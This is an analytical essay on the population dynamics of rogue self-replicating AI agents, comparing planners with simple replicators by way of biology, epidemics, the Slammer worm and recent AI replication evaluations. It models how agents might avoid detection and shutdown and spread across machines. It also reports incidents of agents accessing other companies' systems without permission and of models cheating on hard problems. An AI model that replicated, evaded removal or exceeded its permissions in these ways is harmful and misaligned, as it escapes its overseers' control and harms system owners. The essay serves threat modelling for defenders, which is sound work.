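The simulation favours planners in several ways. Planning used no energy, and the planners had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator moved. The habitual prey could not react to the predator after setting off. A real habit can depend on what the animal sees, such as moving behind the nearest rock when a predator appears, and such a habit might have removed much of the planners' advantage. The simulation also helped the habitual prey, by giving it routes from successful planners. The habitual prey's good results on open grids show that copying a plan can work as well as planning, but not that blind trial and error would have found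 the plan.

### Putting a price on sight and planning

Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022), in *The Introspective Agent*, simulated the predator's side and added penalties. They used reinforcement learning to train a predator and a prey against each other, and varied how fast the predator moved, how far it could see and how much weight its training gave to later rewards, which they called planning ability. At the highest planning setting, a reward 50 steps away kept 60% of its value. At the middle setting, it kept less than 3%.

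The table shows how many prey a predator of average speed caught in 10,000 steps. The last column shows which setting would be best if each step up in planning used as much energy as 20 catches provide:

| Sight | Low planning | Medium planning | High planning | Best at a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 | Low |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 | Low |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 | Medium |

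Planning didn't help a predator with short sight, even when there was no penalty for it. With long sight, the first step up in planning brought 52 more catches and the second only 14, so a penalty of 20 catches per step would make only the first step worthwhile. Pratt and colleagues set their own penalties for sight and planning. When the penalty for long sight was low, the best predator saw far and planned ahead. When it was high, the best predator had short sight and planned little, although the penalty for planning had not changed. A higher penalty for getting information can therefore make planning not worthwhile either.

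Speed often increased the catch more than planning did. At the highest planning setting, the fastest predator with long sight caught almost seven times as many prey as the slowest, while going from low to high planning at average speed only doubled the catch. Planning helped most at average speed. Pratt and colleagues suspect that very fast predators did not need it and very slow ones could not use it.

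However, the setting that Pratt and colleagues call planning changes what training rewards. It does not make the predator compare possible actions when it hunts, so a predator trained to value distant rewards could act entirely from habit. The researchers also subtracted each design's energy use after training, and none of the predators reproduced, so the experiment shows which designs would gain the most energy, not which would spread. Predators trained with long sight still benefited from the higher planning setting when tested with short sight. This matters for AI agents because an ability that developed in one environment may remain useful in another where it would never have developed.

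### Leaving food at the right time

A foraging animal has to decide when to leave a patch of food that is running out. According to the *marginal value theorem*, it should leave when the rate at which it gets food there falls to its average rate over the whole trip, including travel time. The farther apart the patches are, the longer it should stay in each.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether artificial agents would learn this. Each patch gave a reward that started at about 30 and fell by 1% at every step. An agent should then stay about 24 steps in a patch when the patches are three steps apart, and about 40 when they are nine apart.

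DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated with it, stayed in each patch for roughly the right time at all four distances between patches, though usually a little too long, as animals do. PPO, which learns only from what it does in the environment, stayed far too long and wandered between patches. It stayed longest when the patches were closest together, when it should have left soonest. A third agent, R2D2, learned nothing useful.

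This is good evidence that a model of the world can help an agent learn, but weaker evidence that planning is worth the compute it uses. Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any of the agents, so PPO and R2D2 might do much better with other settings. They did not penalise DreamerV2 for the extra compute it used to simulate outcomes, and the agents did not compete or reproduce. DreamerV2 also runs these simulations only during training. When it forages, it chooses each move from a learned policy without simulating the alternatives, so its behaviour is closer to a habit learned through planning than to planning itself.

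### Most living things do not plan

The rarity of planning among living things is an argument for expecting simple replicators to win. Bacteria, plants and fungi do not plan, and the evidence for planning in animals comes mainly from mammals and birds, with jumping spiders and cephalopods as the best candidates among invertebrates. If foresight were usually worth the resources it uses, it ought to be more common after more than three billion years of evolution.

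But a trait can be rare for reasons other than the resources it uses. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals are only moderately good at learning: selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the inherited differences that selection would need, or the harm that better learning does elsewhere may outweigh its benefits. Planning could be rare for the same reasons, though a lack of inherited differences would not hold back AI agents, which can already plan.

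The numbers also depend on *niches*, the different ways organisms survive and reproduce. A bacterium is far too small to have a brain and cannot see anything a metre away, so it has little ability to plan and little to plan for. Bacteria don't succeed by displacing planners, and trillions of them live inside every human. Planners and simple replicators in a rogue population would need the same machines, so they would compete much more directly than people and bacteria do.

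The opposite argument starts from humans, who plan more than any other species. Humans have spread to every continent and grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, while driving many other species extinct. According to this argument, that should not have happened if planning were not worth the compute it uses.

Yet humans are a single lineage, and it is hard to know how much of their success is due to foresight. They also have hands, language and large cooperative groups, and most people rely on techniques that somebody else discovered. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out, and the other great apes are clever but endangered. Choosing humans as the example also introduces a bias, because only a species that plans would ask whether planning is an advantage, however many clever lineages had failed before it.

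Comparisons across many species are more useful than either argument. Kotrschal and colleagues cite studies of animals that people released in new places, which found that large-brained species of mammals, birds and reptiles were more likely to establish themselves, but large-brained fish were not. A rogue agent would also enter an unfamiliar environment, so this gives some support for planners, although it again concerns brain size. More flexible learning is not always an advantage. The pheasants in *The quick are the dead* survived longer in the wild if they were slow to give up an association they had learned.

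### Which costs carry over to software

Every animal has to grow its own brain, which is the largest difference between brains and software. A guppy builds its brain from food that could have gone to its gut or its young, and then has to learn nearly everything for itself. A copy of an AI agent starts with trained weights and any notes its parent made, so a lineage of agents doesn't have to repeat most of the work of building a brain.

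The upkeep of a brain is only partly comparable to the compute used for planning, because an agent can switch its planning off. The flies had a disadvantage even when they were not learning. Planners would have a similar disadvantage when not planning only if they needed a larger model than their rivals.

Some of the losses in these experiments have no close counterpart in software. An AI agent has no gut that must shrink to make room for a brain, and its copies do not age, although their knowledge goes out of date. The colourful males have a loose parallel, because training a model to change one behaviour can unintentionally change others.

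Using foresight is as much a burden for agents as for animals, because each further step of planning multiplies the computing time for both. Mugan and MacIver suggest that this may be why there is less evidence of planning in reptiles, although many of them live on land and see well. Pratt and colleagues note that a machine's battery or budget limits it much as energy limits an animal.

The fly and guppy experiments probably overstate how much planning would burden a rogue agent, but they may also overstate how much it would help, because an animal that learns poorly has much less to fall back on than a simple replicator that runs on a trained model.

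## Whether planning keeps copies from being shut down

In the guppy experiments, large-brained females had fewer young but were more likely to survive a predator. A rogue planner might make a similar trade, copying itself more slowly but losing fewer copies to shutdowns. Whether selection favours this trade depends mainly on how much compute is still free.

### Two ways to count success

Suppose a simple replicator makes 0.5 new copies per existing copy in each period and loses 0.3 of its copies. A planner uses some of its compute for foresight, so it makes 0.36 new copies per existing copy but loses only 0.18 of its copies. The simple replicator's growth rate is 0.20 and the planner's is 0.18, so the simple replicator's share of the population grows.

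*Lifetime copies* are the number of new copies that an average copy makes before it disappears. If 30% of copies disappear each period, a copy lasts an average of 1/0.3, or 3.3, periods. At 0.5 new copies per period, it makes 1.67 new copies. The planner's copies last an average of 5.6 periods and make 2.0 new copies each. Epidemiologists use almost the same measure, the *basic reproduction number*, for the average number of infections that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible.

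The planner makes 28% fewer copies but loses 40% fewer, so it does worse by one measure and better by the other. In absolute numbers, it makes 0.14 fewer copies per period and loses 0.12 fewer.

*Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* connects the two measures for a pathogen inside its host:

growth rate = loss rate × (lifetime copies − 1)

If faster copying always brings more losses, no pathogen that can grow at all has both the most lifetime copies and the fastest growth. A pathogen with the most lifetime copies could copy itself slightly faster and still make almost as many copies. Those copies would arrive sooner, so it would grow faster.

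### When free machines run short

The growth rates above assume that an agent can always find another machine. If only a limited number are within reach and an attempt succeeds only when it finds a free one, copying falls in proportion to the free share, F:

growth rate = F × b − m

Here b is the number of copies an agent would make per period if every machine were free, and m is its loss rate. For the two agents in the example, this gives:

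| Machines still free | Simple replicator | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 86% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.036 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0 |

A type stops growing when F, the share of machines still free, equals m/b, which is 1 divided by its lifetime copies. *Pathogen evolution in finite populations* derives the same result for the share of hosts that remain susceptible to a disease. Simple replicators on their own would stop growing when 60% of the machines were still free. Planners could keep growing until 50% were free, and by then the simple replicators would be shrinking.

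The simple replicators lose their advantage early, when agents occupy only 14% of the machines and both types are still growing quickly. But the planners replace them slowly. With 60% of machines free, the ratio of planners to simple replicators doubles only about every 20 periods.

Selection therefore favours planning more easily in a full environment than in a growing population. In a full environment, planning only has to reduce losses by a larger percentage than it reduces copying. In the earlier example with light losses, planning cut copying by a fifth but halved losses. The planner grew more slowly, but it makes 16 copies over its lifetime, compared with 10 for the simple replicator.

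This seems to conflict with the simulation by Tomlin and colleagues, in which crowding favoured habit over planning. Their automatic agents always got the food when they competed with a planner for it, whereas the formula gives both types an equal chance at each free machine. If simple replicators were quicker to reach free machines, planners could lose up to a sixth of their new copies to them and still grow when 60% of machines are free.

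Defenders can also keep the environment from filling up. If they remove a further 10% of all copies each period, regardless of type, a planner still makes more copies over its lifetime than a simple replicator (1.29 against 1.25). At 15%, the simple replicator makes more (1.11 against 1.09) and wins even in the long run. At 20%, neither type can grow. Indiscriminate removal therefore helps simple replicators compete with planners, while defences that catch careless agents help planners.

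### A virus that led early and lost later

According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, theorists broadly agree that fast-spreading, harmful strains do best early in an epidemic and less well as susceptible hosts run out. Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* using phage lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*.

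The virus can insert its genes into the bacterium's DNA and lie dormant, so that the cell copies it at every division. Or it can multiply inside the cell and burst it, releasing new viruses to infect other cells. A dormant virus also protects its cell from infection by other lambda viruses. The researchers compared the ordinary virus with a mutant that, because of a single mutation, goes dormant less often and bursts more cells.

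Eight vessels of growing bacteria each received equal amounts of the mutant and the ordinary virus, and were sampled every hour. In four vessels, about 1% of the cells carried a virus at the start, and the infection spread to nearly all the other cells in about 10 hours. The mutant's share of the viruses rose for the first seven hours and then fell. In the other four, practically every cell carried a virus at the start, and the mutant's share fell from the beginning.

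Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues later fitted a more detailed model to these data in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics* (2024). They estimated that the ordinary virus went dormant in 35% of infections and the mutant in 3%. They also estimated that dormant mutants became active again, killing their cells, 4.6 times as often as dormant ordinary viruses. At these rates, the ratio of mutants to ordinary viruses would halve about every three days once all the cells were infected.

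The new analysis also showed that lifetime copies don't always predict which type wins. In a culture of uninfected cells, the mutant had a higher basic reproduction number than the ordinary virus (2.20 to 1.48, with overlapping margins of error), but the ordinary virus eventually won. When uninfected cells ran out, the mutant lost its main way of spreading, while the ordinary virus could still multiply whenever its host divided. Lifetime copies predict the long-run winner only if a shortage reduces every type's copying by the same proportion. More generally, the type that can survive with the fewest free hosts wins. A rogue planner would have a further advantage if it could grow without finding free machines, such as by earning enough to rent a larger one from the same company.

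The experiment is good evidence that selection can switch from favouring speed to favouring survival within hours, but it does not show that the switch favours foresight, since neither virus plans. Phage lambda follows a simple rule of going dormant more often when many viruses enter the same cell, a sign that uninfected cells are scarce. A simple replicator could follow a similar rule, copying itself quickly while machines are easy to find and protecting its existing copies when they are not. This would give it some of the planner's advantage with almost no extra compute.

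In a second experiment, virus-resistant bacteria spread in five of six vessels after about 40 hours, and the share of infected bacteria fell. Owners who fix their machines would similarly reduce the number of machines that any type of rogue agent could use.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm of 2003 shows how widely a fast replicator can spread without foresight. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had already fixed. Each copy sent itself to one random address after another.

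*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, one copy would become 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Their fuller analysis, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000.

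Slammer's growth slowed because its copies were competing for bandwidth. After about three minutes, they were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and many networks could carry no more. Soon there were also few vulnerable machines left to infect. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which reduced the congestion but came far too late to limit the spread.

Planning would have seriously handicapped Slammer in its first minutes. A 24-second pause would have left it with a seventh as many copies, though the same pause would hardly matter to a population growing by 12% a day. Planning could not have made up for this by preventing losses, because nobody was removing copies yet.

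Slammer's speed did not determine how many machines it could reach. Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected more than 359,000 machines even though its infections took 37 minutes to double. Slammer's author also made mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so each copy could try only part of the internet. Every copy inherited these mistakes and had no way to detect them.

AI agents spread much more slowly than Slammer. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 36 million times as much space. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that each successful copy took about 50 minutes in the demonstration by Air and colleagues. It also describes the researchers' simulator, in which Claude Opus makes 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is one doubling every 53 minutes, slower than Code Red, and the researchers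 call it an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of easy targets. Unlike Slammer, such a population would still be growing when people began to respond, so its loss rate would matter much sooner.

### Rogue replication since 2024

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, set out a threat model for rogue replication in 2024. AI developers were already familiar with the worry. Air and colleagues point out that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

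*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no single party could shut down a whole rogue population once it was running. An organisation might believe it had switched off its agents while copies kept running elsewhere.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a criterion for when such a population could last: agents must start new copies faster than people take them down, so each agent must make more than one copy on average before it is taken down. Agents can meet this criterion by copying faster or by losing fewer copies, so it favours neither simple replicators nor planners. The paper does distinguish agents that survive only by replacing lost copies from more advanced ones that also revise their strategies, tools and code when conditions change. The advanced agents test each revision before using it, so they could improve partly by trial and error, without much foresight.

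In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence. For example, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. Air and colleagues published much stronger results on copying three months later, but nobody was removing copies in their tests, so the results provide little evidence about persistence.

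METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. If the same was true outside the companies, starting copies was already easier than keeping them running, and planners would have the most to gain in keeping them running. But the agents METR assessed could already plan, so planning alone was not enough to make the deployments highly robust.

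### Being noticed

People may notice an agent without shutting it down at once, and this can still slow its spread. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, argues that detection often restrains diseases more than the death of their hosts does. Consider a cold virus that causes one new infection a day and almost never kills. If killing hosts were its only penalty, a mutation that raised this to 1.01 infections a day would spread even if it also killed about 1% of patients. Colds have never become that deadly. Kennedy suggests that detection often holds such diseases back, because people who are visibly ill stay at home or others avoid them. In terms of lifetime copies, his model becomes

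lifetime copies = b × (1 − f × D) / m

where D is the share of infections that people detect and f is the share of transmission that detection prevents.

A hosting company that detects a rogue agent might let it finish its current contract but refuse to sell it another server. If the company notices half of the simple replicators, and each one noticed loses 40% of its copying, simple replicators lose 20% of their copying overall. Planners that are noticed half as often lose 10%. They therefore make 12.5% more copies over their lifetimes, even though planning prevents no shutdowns, and this gain justifies spending up to 11% of their compute on planning.

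The most direct evidence on whether reasoning protects copies is the Shanghai laboratory's removal test, which found no such benefit in models from 2025. Planners might still attract less attention because they make fewer conspicuous mistakes. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's findings, says that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people they have solved a problem, and that the models often cheat when the problem is hard. An agent that cheated out of habit on somebody else's system would probably be detected, whereas a planner could weigh the risk first.

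Planning could also make an agent easier to notice, because it uses processing time and keeps the agent active for longer. People noticed Slammer's copies largely because of the traffic they produced. The planner in the first example loses 0.18 of its copies per period. If its extra activity raised that loss above 0.216, it would have fewer lifetime copies than the simple replicator. How likely this is depends on the machine. A company that rents out processors expects its customers to use them heavily, but the owner of a household device may notice that it has become slow.

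An agent can also have a low loss rate just because of where it runs. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, reports Anthropic's warning that models copying themselves across poorly secured devices would be hard to shut down because they would have no central switch. According to The Indian Express, one of Anthropic's tests used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. If nobody looks after such devices, even a simple replicator might last a long time on them, while a planner would have very little compute for planning. Sceptics quoted in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) doubt that models could move efficiently or find enough compute this way.

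Both types become harder to hide as their populations grow. Suppose each simple replicator has a 1% chance per week of leading investigators to the whole population, and each planner has a 0.5% chance. With 100 copies, the weekly chance of discovery is 63% for simple replicators and 39% for planners. With 1,000 copies, it is above 99% for both. Careful planning can therefore delay the discovery of a growing population but probably not prevent it. Discovery could be especially damaging if many copies depended on a single planner.

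### How quickly people respond

Recent incidents suggest that even very busy agents can escape attention for some time. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) gives a timeline of the OpenAI incident, in which about 1,200 agents worked together without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between May and July 2026, and about 700 of them took part in activity that reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

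These agents were working on tests, not trying to keep copies running. The date of a public statement also shows only roughly when a company discovered a problem. Responses can be fairly quick, since the hijacked network that Google's analysts described lost its access to AI models after about a day.

Removing each copy after one day would not stop agents that found targets as easily as those in the tests by Air and colleagues. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs. If every attempt took 50 minutes, it would need about two and a half hours per copy, and each copy would make nearly 10 others before somebody removed it. Planning to avoid removal would add little to such rapid growth. But if finding each suitable machine took two days, a copy that lasted one day would make only half a copy on average, and the population would die out. To survive, the agents would have to find machines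 more than twice as fast or make their copies last longer than two days.

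## Whether rogue AI populations would evolve at all

The comparisons between planners and simple replicators assume that agents differ in how much they plan and that their copies inherit these differences. If every agent in a rogue population were an exact copy of one original, each would plan as much as the original did, however large the population grew.

### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. None of these conditions requires DNA. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich add that a population can meet the conditions to a greater or lesser degree.

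Copied AI agents easily meet two of the three conditions for natural selection, heredity and differences in reproduction. A copied weights file resembles the original more closely than any animal resembles its parents, and populations of agents that plan different amounts will seldom grow at exactly the same rate. The third condition, variation, is harder to meet. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because the viruses reproduce without mutating, and Hintze argues that a language model that only copies its own weights file cannot evolve.

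Two exact copies can still behave differently, since a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and each copy meets different situations. One might compare ten hosting companies while the other takes the first on the list. But if both then pass on the original weights and instructions, their offspring inherit no difference between them, so selection cannot make either behaviour more common.

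An agent is more than its weights, though. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), tools, code and policies among the things that could persist from one agent to the next. They want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Several of its parts could change how much an agent plans:

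| Part | How copies could come to differ | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning, which is further training | The model reasons more or less |
| Base model | A copy installs a different model | Planning gets better or worse, and takes more or less compute |
| Instructions and skill files | An agent rewrites them before copying itself | Copies plan first, or follow a routine |
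| Memory | Each agent adds what it has learned | A stored answer replaces a plan |
| Settings | An agent changes a value | Reasoning effort goes up or down |

Changes to an agent's settings and instructions are also unlikely to break it. By contrast, in Hintze's simplest self-replicating model, 17 of 60 offspring over three generations had copying errors, and every error was fatal because nearly all the inherited text was working code.

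Agents can also take files from agents that are not their parents, which makes inheritance less reliable. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more AI systems borrow from each other, the more their lines of descent tangle and the less natural selection explains. If planners could copy a simple replicator's fast routine the day after it appeared, the routine would spread without the simple replicators becoming more common.

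### How fast selection works

Suppose that simple replicators start as 1% of a population and grow by 0.05 a day more than planners. To reach 99%, the ratio of simple replicators to planners has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. If growth is continuous, this takes

t = ln(9,801) / 0.05 = 184 days

The time is inversely proportional to the advantage:

| Growth advantage per day | Days from 1% to 99% |
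|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 |
| 0.05 | 184 |
| 0.10 | 92 |
| 0.20 | 46 |

With an advantage of 0.05, a variant that started as one copy in 10,000 would need another 92 days to reach 1%, and an early shutdown could easily wipe it out before then. Selection is much faster when the advantage is large. In Hintze's population of tiny models, two mutations that made copying more accurate spread to every working model within 16 generations.

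Developers may change the population faster than selection does. The Claude and GPT models that Air and colleagues tested were released three to six months apart, and some were far better at copying themselves than the previous version. In 90 days, about the shortest gap between releases, an advantage of 0.05 a day would take a type from 1% of the population to only 48%. Simple replicators would need an advantage of about 0.10 a day to go from 1% to 99% in that time.

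A new model could enter a rogue population with a newly escaped agent. If that agent's line had a growth rate 0.20 per day higher than the others' and started as one copy in 10,000, it would make up 99% of the population after 69 days. The agent's planning habits would spread with its descendants, even if those habits slowed their growth slightly, because the better model would more than make up for it. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. The mix of planners and simple replicators would then depend mostly on how people had set up the agents that escaped with the best models.

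Existing agents might instead install the new model themselves and keep their old instructions. Selection on the instructions could then continue across models, although a habit that saved compute with the old model might waste it with the new one. Either way, a small difference in growth is unlikely to determine the makeup of the population while models are improving this quickly. It would matter more if progress slowed, or if rogue agents could only reach machines too small to run newer models.

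### Domesticated or feral

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In Boudry's summary (*The Selfish Machine*, 2025), companies produce different models, each generation builds on the last, and the market keeps the ones that do best. Hendrycks concluded that competition would favour selfish and deceptive AI.

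Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but reject the conclusion. Dogs also vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet breeders have made most dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. If people do, the population is *domesticated* and evolves towards whatever they want, which may be dangerous if they want weapons. If the animals regain control, they become *feral*, and blind selection takes over again.

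The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make almost the same distinction in a 2026 paper. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls, as it did in Tierra.

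The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to the second kind of scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that current systems remain domesticated. His test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code. He compares it to corn breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected that when anyone can copy and modify an open model, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that most domestic crops and animals came about this way.

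In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite the experiments in which agents broke into machines and copied themselves. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They also doubt that breeding is safe, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future copies do not depend on how well it deceives anyone, so there is no feedback from which a selfish drive could evolve. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

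A rogue AI population is feral by definition, so much of this dispute does not apply to it. Both sides agree that selection could act on such a population and that the results could be dangerous. They also agree that imperfect attempts to remove the agents would favour those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

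He also thinks that blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for self-preservation or dominance. Selection could change how much agents plan much faster, because developers have already built agents that can either plan or follow a routine. It would only have to change how often they do each. If agents copied themselves once a week, 184 days would be about 26 generations.

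The first rogue agents would still carry the effects of domestication. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs keep many traits that breeders gave them, such as tail wagging. A rogue population that began with a few copies of a commercial model would likewise inherit that model's reasoning habits, which its developer chose for paying users.

### Descendants that agents design

Agents can differ from their parents by design as well as by random mutation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a designed successor may have little in common with its parent, and the change has a direction. Harris therefore replaces the usual picture of a population wandering over a landscape with an endlessly branching tree, in which each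 program has some probability of producing each possible successor and no lineage returns to an earlier program.

In this model, people control fitness by deciding how much compute each program's descendants get. Nobody would decide this in a rogue population, but the mathematics still works if fitness means the number of working copies a program leaves. But it also requires each program's fitness to stay fixed. Harris leaves out communication, coalitions and any response to what others are doing, so the model cannot produce the stable mixes of types, or the cycles, that arise when a type's success depends on how common it is.

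A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which its line multiplies per generation. Suppose program A and all its descendants multiply by 1.2 in each generation, while program B multiplies by 1.5 but its descendants multiply by only 1.1. B's line is ahead for three generations and behind from the fourth, and its share then shrinks towards zero. A program can therefore lose because it designs poor successors, however fit the program itself is.

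Designed evolution does not have to make a population fitter. If every program's only successor is slightly less fit than itself, fitness falls in every generation, and selection cannot stop the fall because it has no alternatives to choose from. A designer could also deliberately accept a temporary fall to take its lineage across a fitness valley.

Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement and eventually take over almost the whole population. The result does not imply that selection favours planners or simple replicators as such, since a locked copy could be either.

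In another version of the model, people reward both real ability and successful deception, and the two rewards add up, so selection drives both traits to their maximum. Harris suggests that allocating compute by automatic tests would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

### What a planner could do about selection

An AI that plans could notice that copies which plan less are multiplying faster, and it might object if those copies no longer worked towards its goals. It could respond by copying itself exactly, redesigning its descendants or removing variants. A bacterium, by contrast, cannot notice that its descendants are losing the ability to survive outside a test tube.

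**Exact copying** is the easiest of these for software, and blind selection can also produce it. In one of Hintze's experiments, each tiny model wrote the program that copied and mutated its weights to make offspring. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating altogether. In all 12, nearly every working model had turned the instruction that mutated the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. These models took over because none of their offspring had harmful mutations. Hintze then ran 80 more populations with no credit for offspring identical to their parents, and all of them died out.

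A lineage that stops varying can no longer improve by selection, which is a serious problem for a simple replicator whose routine has stopped working. A planner loses less, because an exact copy of it can still work out a new response. Exact copying also protects abilities that the lineage is not using. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that did not affect its success. After 300 steps of imperfect copying, 26 of them contained errors, and the lineage answered only 84 of the 100 questions correctly. An exact copier would have kept all 100 facts. Exact copying could likewise preserve a planner's ability to plan while it followed a routine during a long calm period.

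Exact copying prevents new differences but preserves those that already exist between lineages. If a planner and a simple replicator both copy themselves perfectly, but the simple replicator's growth rate is 0.05 per day higher, it still goes from 1% to 99% of the population in 184 days. Selection stops only when a single type is left, and it resumes when another agent escapes.

**Redesigning descendants** can be faster than selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two in a model with two possible actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The first action succeeds with probability p, and a share f of a lineage chooses it. Individuals that choose the wrong action leave no offspring, so a lineage that always chooses the same action dies out the first time it fails. Growth is fastest when f equals p, and the growth lost per generation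 by any other choice is

p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If the first action succeeds 70% of the time and a lineage splits evenly between the two actions, the loss is 0.082. On average, this leaves the lineage about 8% smaller after each generation than it could have been.

With selection alone, a population adapts only as lineages that already have the right f spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Adaptation is faster if individuals learn and pass on what they learn, and faster still if they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove this order for cases where learning is effective enough. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, but the gain has an upper limit when the problem is hard.

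If a planner's tests measure the wrong thing, testing more variants only brings its lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. For example, it might keep the descendants that start new copies fastest when people are shutting down exactly those copies. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake because it acts on what actually happens, but the correction may be slow. A planner that redesigns its descendants therefore remains subject to selection whenever its predictions are wrong.

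Redesign also uses compute, though how much depends on what the planner changes. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, train a new model from its own output. After about two days on a rented data-centre processor, the new model kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. Rewriting instructions takes almost no compute by comparison. Another of Hintze's lineages, which varied only the part of its inherited text that controlled a simple game, found a perfect solution in 107 steps. A planner could likewise copy its weights exactly and experiment only with its instructions.

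Deliberately changing a few agents can cancel the effect of selection. The *Price equation*, which Harris uses to introduce the model, splits the change in a population's average into the effect of unequal reproduction and the effect of differences between parents and offspring. Suppose half the agents spend 40% of their compute on planning and the rest spend none, so the average is 20%. If the number of planners grows by 24% in a week and the number of non-planners by 30%, selection lowers the average to 19.5%. Turning planning on in 2.3% of the non-planners each week would restore the average to 20%.

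Removing variants is harder, because the planner first has to find them. If copies that stop planning have a growth rate 0.05 per day higher than the rest, the planner has to remove more than 5% of them every day to keep their share from rising. Searching for them also uses compute, while rival lineages can spend theirs on copying. Removal might still be worthwhile if careless variants would draw attention to the whole lineage. The same problem arises when a planner depends on workers that may stop obeying it.

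### Selection between planners

Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence increases. They argue that highly intelligent AI systems would direct their own evolution by explicit criteria, and they see no reason for such systems to submit to a "bumbling process". This is plausible within a lineage that one planner controls. But if several planners compete for the same machines, selection can act on their criteria.

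Suppose one planner designs descendants that share its values as closely as possible, and its lineage grows by 0.15 a day. Another designs only for growth, and its lineage grows by 0.20 a day. Neither lineage contains random variation, but the second still goes from 1% to 99% of the combined population in 184 days. Harris's lineage exponent applies to this case because it measures how well a lineage's designs multiply, regardless of what the designer wanted.

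The first planner might foresee this and also design its descendants for growth, at least until the competition was over. Christiano's argument about patient agents gives it a reason to, because its values have no influence if its lineage disappears. It would then deliberately make the changes that selection would otherwise have made to the population, and probably make them sooner. If planning less made its descendants grow faster, it might design them to plan less.

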